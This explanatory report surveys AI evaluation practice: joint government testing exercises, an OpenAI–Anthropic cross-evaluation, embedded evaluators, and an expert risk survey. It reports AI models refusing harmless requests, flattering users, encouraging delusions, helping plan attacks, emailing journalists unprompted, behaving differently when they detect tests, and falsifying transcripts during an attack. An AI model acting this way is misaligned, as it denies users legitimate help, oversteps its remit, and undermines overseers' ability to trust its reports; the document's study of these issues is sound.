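Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and between 33% and 57% depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, averaged 23%, and between 14% and 35%. These rates are far below those for conversation in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different. Not every failure was dangerous, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they couldn't carry them out.

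English came out slightly ahead overall, but only because of model A. There were too few tasks to say much about any one language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The members also ran each test only once.

This time two models acted as judges, and the human graders had the judges' verdicts on a separate sheet. The judges disagreed with people on an average of about 23% and 28% of the tasks. They were too lenient in most languages, but in Mandarin both were stricter than people. Several agents started on a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges counted it as a pass. One judge also noted that an agent had begun a task, but still recorded the result as an outright refusal.

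Tools made translation harder, because the members had to decide which parts of the code to translate. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail and spoil the result. Unrealistic tools also caused problems in English. A simulated search of the code-sharing site GitHub didn't accept the site's usual commands, but agents kept using them. In at least seven English cases, an agent seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. One invented an identity as asked and then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. It is hard to know whether that agent would have done the same with a real application form.

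### Which settings mattered?

The UK led the cybersecurity part. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it ran two open models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. The models made ten attempts at each task. The teams agreed on a baseline and then changed one setting at a time. Staff from Australia, Canada, Kenya, Korea and the AI Office analysed the transcripts.

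In one set of baseline runs, model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench, and model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect overall, partly because the agents found ways round a missing tool. Doubling the limit on the text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. The pilot's reading test had been much more sensitive to its prompt, so teams evidently can't assume that a setting with little effect in one test will have little effect in another.

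In their full report, Seah and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, hurt model E's performance but not model F's. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reverses the two models. The summary probably swapped the labels, because in the detailed data model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures.

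The transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. One Intercode task told the agents to open a file called encrypt.txt when its real name was encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test environment couldn't reach, and both agents failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's.

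These faults could explain much of the difference between the two models. If the same shares apply to the Intercode scores above, and every failed attempt that showed signs of a fault is left out, model F succeeds in about 68% of the remaining attempts and model E in about 70%. The gap shrinks from 11 points to 2. These adjusted scores overstate both models' abilities, since a better agent could have found another way to solve many of the affected tasks. Still, if a government used the original scores to decide which model needed more caution, its decision might have depended as much on faults in the test as on the models' abilities.

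### What the members agree on

Members discussed these lessons with researchers and companies at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. They should choose prompts and settings that fit the test's purpose, and check the quality of their results even when money is short. A report should describe each test separately and state its main findings in terms that non-specialists understand. Results should include estimates of uncertainty and reflect realistic conditions, and evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

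Few people would object to any of this, but the members left the harder questions open. They have not settled whether every test should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm. They also do not know what evaluators with little money should do first, how flexible a standard report should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. The members could not agree on what to share, because publishing a method lets others check it but might help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

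### From objective to debugging

In July 2026 the network turned part of this consensus into practical advice, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for third-party evaluators who run existing tests that software can score, and it builds on a draft standard from the American standards institute. The steps are:

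1. Decide why the test is necessary. Comparing several models is a different objective from finding out whether one of them could help hackers.
2. Define the construct, the exact ability to be measured, such as answering graduate-level science questions. If it has several parts, measure them separately.
3. Choose a benchmark that measures this construct. Read some of the questions, and check that they are neither too easy nor too hard and that the model is unlikely to have seen them in training.
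4. Write a protocol that fixes which questions to use, how to put them to the model, how many attempts to allow and how to score the answers.
5. Carry out elicitation by trying different prompts and settings, and record every change and its effect.
6. Run a small trial first, then the full test. Keep complete logs, including the version of the model, the company that hosts it and all the settings.
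7. Debug throughout. Read transcripts, especially of failures, and look for cheating, broken tasks and signs that the model knows it is in a test. Compare the scores with the developer's own, since a hosting company may be running a degraded copy.

For elicitation, the network recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 70% with each. If chance affects each prompt independently, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, but its expected score on fresh questions will still be 70%.

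The division works badly for small benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would be left for the final score, and models E and F would each be expected to solve about one of them. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

The advice also requires that scoring always be comparable, so evaluators should use the same criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings can differ when the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may lead evaluators to seriously underestimate another.

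Suppose model X scores 70% with a standard prompt and 85% with its best prompt, while model Y scores 75% and 78%. A customer who will use the standard prompt should choose Y. A government with a risk threshold of 80% should worry about X, but a test that used only the standard prompt would have put both models below the threshold. In the pilot, some differences in results came from software that misread correct answers, which was a fault to repair. Another came from the American team's better prompt on the reading test, which was legitimate if the aim was to find the model's best performance.

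If prompts can differ between models, a model may do better just because somebody worked harder on its prompts. A government that spends a month on one company's model and a day on another's can't fairly compare the results. Evaluators could standardise the effort instead of the prompts, for example by allowing the same number of staff hours for each model. The records required in step 5 would at least show whether the effort had been similar.

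The document leaves out a lot. It does not cover how to build new tests, and it omits:

- AI agents, although the network says many of the same practices apply to them.
- Attempts to get round a model's safeguards.
- Assessments that need specialist expertise.
- Propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.
- Human uplift studies.
- Open-world evaluations, a newer field.

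These include the methods most relevant to the 2026 incidents and to measuring marginal risk. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two governments could follow every step, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

### Matching the effort to the risk

Testing everything thoroughly would cost too much, and the network refers evaluators with limited resources to Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. The office can require developers to test their most advanced models, but EU law requires its demands to be proportionate. This means that a test must pass three checks:

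- It must be suitable, which means that it tells the regulator something useful about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- It must be necessary, so no less burdensome test would be equally informative. The burden includes staff time, computing power and interference with the developer's business.
- It must be balanced, so that the burden is not clearly excessive for what the regulator learns.

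Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the first results are unclear or worrying. Their example is the risk that criminals will use a model to find unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval shows the model the part of the code that contains a planted flaw. If the model can't exploit the flaw even with this help, it is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is closer to what security experts do and takes more work to set up. CyberGym has the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. All three can be necessary, because each provides a level of information that the others can't provide at a lower cost.

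Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, a cheap test costs 1 unit per model and a thorough test costs 20. Testing every model thoroughly costs 2,000 units. If every model instead gets the cheap test first, and it flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, only those 27 need the thorough test and the total falls to 640 units. The cheap test misses one dangerous model, which then gets no further testing.

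The plan assumes that models that fail the cheap test really lack the dangerous capability. If broken files or bad prompts make the test miss 4 of the 10 dangerous models, the cost falls slightly, to 580, so nobody would notice the problem from the budget. The advice on debugging is therefore particularly important for cheap tests, since faults like those the network found in Intercode can make a capable model look harmless.

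Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the developer's size and capacity. This is fair to small companies, but a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's. Mougan and colleagues also admit that nobody has a good way yet to measure how informative a test is or to weigh that against its cost, so regulators will still have to use their judgement.

### Can tests of available models help with unreleased ones?

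Most of the models in the exercises were open-weight. A government worried about an internal model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack learns almost nothing about it from tests of Llama's arithmetic. The network accepts part of this objection. It said readers should not use the results of the second exercise to judge whether any system was unsafe or fit for release.

The joint exercises are more useful for checking the tests than for assessing the models. A wrong file name, a poor translation or a program that misreads answers will also distort the results for an unreleased model. Governments can find such faults by testing a model that anyone can download, without asking a developer for access or risking a leak.

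Other lessons may not carry over. UK AISI warns that a more capable model might make good use of the extra tokens that models E and F wasted, so a token limit that was generous in 2025 could lead testers to underestimate a newer agent. The members found many of the faults by reading transcripts, but these may also become less reliable. Agents falsified parts of some transcripts in the July 2026 attack.

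Another weakness is the slow pace of the work. The best-practice document came a year after the exercise on agents and still leaves agents out. At the doubling rate the UN panel reports, the length of software tasks that agents can complete grew by a factor of 3 to 8 in that year. The document doesn't mention a fourth exercise.

The network could make its methods more relevant without giving all ten members access to an unreleased model. One member with access could run the shared protocol and tell the others only which parts of the test had failed. This would help them improve the test without revealing how capable the model was.

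## Companies test each other's models and admit outside evaluators

Anyone can test a model that its developer has released for download, but outsiders can test an unreleased one only if the developer lets them. Companies have asked rivals to test their models and have also let third-party evaluators do so. A 2023 proposal would have brought developers and evaluators into one organisation.

### A consortium that would choose the evaluator

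*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a consortium of developers and third-party evaluators from around the world. It would pass information between its members and governments, write testing standards and advise regulators. If an evaluator found a dangerous new ability, the consortium would quickly warn the other members and help developers respond together, for example by pausing.

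The consortium could also decide which evaluators test which models. A developer that wanted to train an advanced model would apply to the consortium, which would classify the model mainly by its scale. Evaluators accredited for particular risks would test the most advanced models throughout training. Other evaluators would test the rest just as rigorously, but would not need to look as hard for unexpected abilities.

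The reason for taking this choice away from developers is that they could otherwise shop around. Suppose each of five evaluators would wrongly approve a certain dangerous model 20% of the time, independently of the others. A developer that can try all five and show only a favourable report has a

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

chance of getting one. If the consortium assigned one evaluator at random, the chance would be 20%. If it assigned two and required both to approve, it would be 4%. Shopping around also rewards the laxest evaluators with the most customers, so standards could fall over time.

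The consortium would set the price of each test and could offer more for tests of risks that too few evaluators were covering. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the consortium's own funding for later, planning to consult the people affected and hold workshops before writing a final proposal and seeking funds.

No such body was assigning evaluators to OpenAI or Anthropic in late 2026, and both companies chose their own. State institutes have taken on some of the work on standards. Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce that Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the consortium might complement.

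Another difficulty was the shortage of evaluators. In September 2023 the proposal listed six known third-party evaluators. Of the established ones, only the RAND Corporation had a strong record of objective research, and the others had close ties to the companies. The list included Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. OpenAI chose both Apollo Research and METR as assessors in 2026, so companies still depend partly on the same small group.

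### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated on a much smaller scale. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and the same tests run on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

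Both companies tested each other's models through the ordinary interface for software developers. Anthropic's team could send prompts and read the answers, but had to leave out any test that relied on a model's private reasoning. Each company also relaxed some safety filters outside its models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore show how the models tend to behave with those filters relaxed, and ChatGPT users may never have encountered the same behaviour.

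In the most laborious test, a version of Claude played the user and invented the situations, starting from 250 prompts. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations without being told which model had taken part. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 conversations of 80 turns.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, including plans for terrorist attacks, when their instructions encouraged them to be permissive. A simple request was usually enough. In one conversation, a simulated financial professional asked GPT-4.1 about a 68-year-old widow who was worried about volatility. The model recommended putting 55% of her money into shares, including risky leveraged funds and cryptocurrency, and calculated that the firm's fees would rise from about 1% a year to around 3%. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but resisted more. Claude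 Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious.

That caution also led o3 to refuse harmless requests in about 4% of conversations in these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. The worst cases, in which a model encouraged a user's apparent delusions, were especially common with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

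All the models also occasionally reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists about luxury hotels that were getting far more water than the slums. Anthropic had first reported this behaviour in its own models, and might have continued to treat it as specific to Claude if it hadn't tested other companies' models.

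Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's half of the exercise. VentureBeat reports that the two companies agreed on one broad point, that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. This agreement is useful evidence because the companies used different tests.

The comparison between companies is weaker. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and they didn't work with OpenAI's flagship o3-pro. Anthropic also tested its own models with extended reasoning switched off, although o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models. Claude wrote the scenarios, played the user and graded the answers, so a blind spot in Claude could have affected every stage. Bowman and colleagues sensibly offer broad impressions instead of a precise ranking.

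The exercise also came too late to affect release decisions, because all the models were already public. By the time the companies published, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was much less sycophantic. The companies called the exercise a pilot, but neither included the other among the evaluators it named in autumn 2026.

### What each level of access can show

An evaluator that can only send queries to a model learns how it responds to those queries. If a thousand test conversations produce no harmful answer, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that harmful answers occur in less than about 0.3% of conversations, or 3,000 in a million, and only if the test conversations resemble real ones.

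A model may behave differently in tests than in real use if it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, an evaluator will see about two failures and put the rate at 0.2%. An evaluator that can also read the model's internal reasoning could set aside the 900 cases where the model mentioned a test and calculate the correct rate of 2% from the other 100, but only if the model writes down that it has noticed a test.

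Evaluators with access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) can look for the causes of its behavior. They can examine its internal activity for signs of deception, or train away its refusals to see what it could do without them. Checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, can show when an unwanted behavior first appeared, and the training data and records of what the training rewarded may explain why. A company can let evaluators do much of this on its own machines without giving them a copy of the weights.

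Evaluators can learn from staff and documents what the company knew, which tests it skipped and whether it followed its own rules. For example, if a company's safety policy requires a monitor to check every agent but somebody switched the monitor off for a week, an evaluator might find out from an engineer or a maintenance log, but could not find out by testing the model.

It matters who picks the engineer. If five of a company's 200 researchers know about the monitor, an evaluator who interviews ten at random has a 23% chance of meeting one of them. The evaluator's best hope is that one of the five comes forward, or that the evaluator can search the messages in which they discussed the monitor.

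### From employee-like access to approved lists

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". In it he committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would have employee-like access and would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called employee-like access "a great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, in a post quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

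Anthropic acted first. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. It also named two other evaluators, the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, make narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier.

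OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors, each with a different task:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.) It also expects to test the company's monitoring.
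- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

The terms vary a lot, even between evaluators at the same company.

| Evaluator and company | What it may see | Which employees it may talk to | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
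| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Its findings without approval, after limited redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, code, training data and results | Those OpenAI has approved | Two reports, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Those OpenAI has approved | Findings on released models only, after OpenAI's redactions |

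The table combines details from several accounts. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's redactions cover such things as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from them because of security, intellectual property or technical obstacles, but not merely because the information looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

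Transluce is unusually frank about the pilot's conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will see the private reasoning of the models it tests, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about internal models. It says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

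Outside researchers made the same complaint about the whole programme. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily deter an employee with something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

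In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. This seems fair, since OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings. The work may well make the models safer, but it is hard to count as independent assessment.

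By the start of December 2026, METR was working inside Anthropic and had published its November estimate of how much AI had sped up the company's research. At least eight of the eleven weeks that estimate was based on came before the October announcement. OpenAI had signed agreements, but its embedded assessors had barely begun. Transluce's six-week assessment was due to start in early December and run into January, and Apollo's four-month assessment could not end before mid-March.

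### A voluntary accord and a law in Illinois

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the accord's promise on outside evaluation as a partnership with independent external "auditors or evaluators". OpenAI describes it as independent assessment of its safety controls and presents its November programme as a way to keep it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

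It is unclear from these descriptions whether outside evaluators must assess how dangerous the models are or only verify that the company's controls work as promised. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a signatory that allowed only verification would face no penalty.

Illinois law SB 315, which Anthropic supported as a bill, requires outside audits every year from 2028. Companies can't lawfully skip these audits the way they can let a six-week pilot lapse. But a developer could train and use several internal models between yearly audits. Evaluators embedded in a company all year could notice problems as they arise. The two approaches would complement each other if the yearly auditor also checked that the embedded evaluators had received the access they were promised.

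Embedded evaluators can report what they find, but the company still decides whether to stop a training run or a release. The Decoder reported that Amodei called in June for compulsory third-party tests for four kinds of risk and for a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds embedded evaluators to his list of principles for legislation. If both proposals became law, the agency could act on evidence from the embedded evaluators.

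### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

Evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill, as METR and Redwood Research did when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over what the assessors examine or let it set different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support much of the criticism.

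Anthropic compares its arrangement with the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison works for access but not for independence. A bank inspector answers to a regulator, and the bank can't choose a different one or ask the inspector to leave.

Evaluators have found ways to limit the problem. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Readers will then at least know where the gaps are. Transluce will also record its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make companies' terms easier to compare.

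It also helps when evaluators refuse payment from companies, although this leaves them dependent on donors and may keep their teams small. A company can still influence them through its power to approve staff and grant access. The consortium's solution is to have an independent body assign the evaluator, so that the company doesn't choose its own. A regulator could do the same by drawing at random from a list of qualified evaluators.

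A rival depends less on the developer than a paid evaluator does. In 2025 Anthropic could publish unflattering findings about GPT-4.1 without worrying about its next contract, and it had a commercial interest in finding faults. But OpenAI was testing Claude at the same time, so each company also had a reason to be lenient. They exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings, which was reasonable but also gave each a chance to ask for softer wording.

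### Cooperation between rivals and competition law

Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to raise prices or limit output, and some of these plans come close to such agreements. The consortium would have to fix the price of evaluations. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that American antitrust law also applies to non-profits, and suggest that regulators could set the prices or that the law might make an exception.

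The danger depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. If two companies run safety tests on each other's public models and publish the results, both remain free to compete, and customers learn more about what they are buying. An agreement to slow development is much closer to a restriction on output, even if the motive is safety. In Amodei's second step, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to AI progress, with government involvement where necessary. A law or a formal exemption would protect companies better than a safety motive alone.

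Third-party evaluators can also assess rival companies without the companies having to exchange anything. METR could in principle run the same test at OpenAI and Anthropic and report only whether each had crossed a common risk threshold. However, any flaw in METR's method would then affect both results, so it would be unwise to rely on METR alone.

### What evaluators must keep secret

Evaluators with deep access learn things that competitors and hostile governments would like to know, such as how a company trains its models and how much computing power it uses. This is a greater concern when people from one organisation work inside two rival companies, as METR's staff are due to do.

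Companies can reduce the risk without shutting evaluators out. OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is hard to avoid, but a company could misuse it to exclude a critic, so evaluators should be able to say publicly when a company rejects someone.

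Redactions are harder for outside readers to judge. METR can say publicly whether it thinks one of Anthropic's redactions is justified, without revealing the redacted material. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, as they do with the conclusions of its redacted November report.

OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models is more worrying, because an internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce will send its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a government institute also received the unredacted report, under its own secrecy rules, somebody outside OpenAI and Transluce could act on a serious finding without making it public.

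## A survey of 272 experts ranks the risks of AI

Assessors have to ask experts whether they expect AI to put millions of people out of work by 2030, because neither incident counts nor tests can show this, even when evaluators have full access to a company's models. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries compared 24 risks. The core team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method.

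### How the Delphi method works

A Delphi study has four steps:

1. Each expert answers the questions privately and gives reasons.
2. The organisers remove the names and show everyone the range of answers and the reasons.
3. The experts revise their answers if they want to. The organisers may repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. The organisers measure how much disagreement remains.

Private answers keep the most famous expert from swaying the others, as can happen in a committee. The feedback then clears up misunderstandings. If one expert gives a risk a low rating because she forgot to count financial losses, another's comment may remind her. Experts who understand each other and still disagree should keep their answers, and the last step should show that disagreement.

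Saeri and colleagues ran the survey in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and could read one another's comments, which had an AI-generated summary at the top. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) criticises Delphi studies and similar methods for losing the conditions experts attach to their answers, defining consensus inconsistently and revealing little about how organisers combine experts' reasons. It proposes AI-supported summaries, supervised by experts, as part of the remedy. Such summaries save time, but experts who read nothing else will miss any argument the summaries leave out.

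### Who took part

The team emailed people from its own database, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves on a public form. It invited 826 people by the first two routes, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. All participants needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

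The panel was international but unbalanced. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, while 17 people were in Asia and two in Africa. Universities employed 102 participants and other research organisations employed 54. Only 12 worked for governments and nine for frontier AI companies, so few of the experts can have seen unreleased models.

### What they ranked highest

The 24 risks come from a list that MIT researchers compiled from 74 earlier frameworks. It includes discrimination, fraud, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

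For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad it might get by September 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice. They first assumed that companies and governments would add no new precautions against AI risks, and then that both would take practical, cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity without new precautions:

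| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | Chance of catastrophe, practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With precautions, five stayed above 10%: three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5%.

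The order of the top five means very little because their averages are so close. The categories also overlap, so their percentages should not be added together. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count as a dangerous capability or as a weapon. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance could be as low as the largest single estimate, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

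Average severity can mislead too. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm has an average of 3, and so does one with equal chances of level 1 and level 5. The first would kill at most 99 people, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million. A government deciding which risks to prioritize should therefore pay more attention to the chance of catastrophe than to the average.

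### Where they agreed, and who should act

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it, on scales from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most were exactly on it. (They put the second requirement at over 60% in one place and over 50% in another.)

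Experts agreed most at the extremes of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This difference is more impressive than it looks, because three of the five possible answers are within one point of the middle of the scale and only two are within one point of the top.

The experts' views on severity differed most over catastrophe. In comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals, some thought disaster was unlikely but could happen very fast, while others thought it was implausible with current designs. Saeri and colleagues set no rule for what counted as consensus on severity and instead report the spread of answers.

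The study reports ratings only for the panel as a whole, so it isn't possible to tell whether the nine people from frontier companies were less worried than the academics. Specialists and the wider panel did differ on overreliance on AI. Those who knew about the risk ranked it 20th for severity, but it came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of the lists.

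For nearly every risk, the experts held developers of general-purpose AI highly responsible, along with the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. The experts considered users and the public the most vulnerable but gave them much less responsibility. Saeri and colleagues compare this with aviation, where passengers face the danger and engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. They argue that developers have too little incentive to act on their own, and that regulation, liability or compulsory insurance could make developers bear more of the cost of harm.

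That argument is sound economics, but the survey only partly supports it. The experts did not assess whether any particular measure would work or what it would cost. Their views on responsibility also depend on values, so better evidence about AI might not settle the remaining disagreements.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all experts put a risk at 5% and half put it at 20%, so the true average is 12.5%. If 30% of the more worried half and 10% of the other half answer the survey, the response rate is 20%, the same as for the invitations the team could track, but the average answer is over 16%. Further rounds can't correct this because they don't include the experts who didn't respond.

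Agreement can also rise because people leave between rounds. Suppose 86 of 100 experts are within one point of the median. If five of the 14 dissenters tire of being in the minority and drop out, 86 of the remaining 95 are within one point, and the group passes 90% without anyone changing their mind. In the real study, 58 people did not finish, though they may have been no more likely to dissent than those who did.

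Experts can still see how popular an opinion is when answers are anonymous, and some may move towards the middle because it looks safe. Experts may also share errors, which pooling their answers does not remove.

The ranking is also uncertain, because different people rated different risks and some fields may attract more worried people than others. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone chose from the full list, but many respondents were judging risks outside their own field.

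### Forecasts that can be scored

One way to find out whether experts deserve trust is to ask them for predictions that can be checked later. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to forecast the answers to 172 questions. It knew the answers to 38 of them by the time it published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

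Both groups had underestimated AI. On average the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the progress that actually occurred on four AI measures, and the domain experts had given 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The superforecasters' score on this question would be

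(1 − 0.023)² = 0.95

and the experts' 0.84. Zero is perfect, and someone who had simply said 50% would have scored 0.25. A single miss proves little, since events with a 10% chance should happen a tenth of the time, but the misses on AI all pointed the same way. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress.

The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, which supports pooling forecasts, but it was no more accurate than a simple formula that extended existing trends. The institute also found almost no link between accuracy on the short-term questions and views on long-term risks, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks is not yet a reason to trust someone's views on catastrophe.

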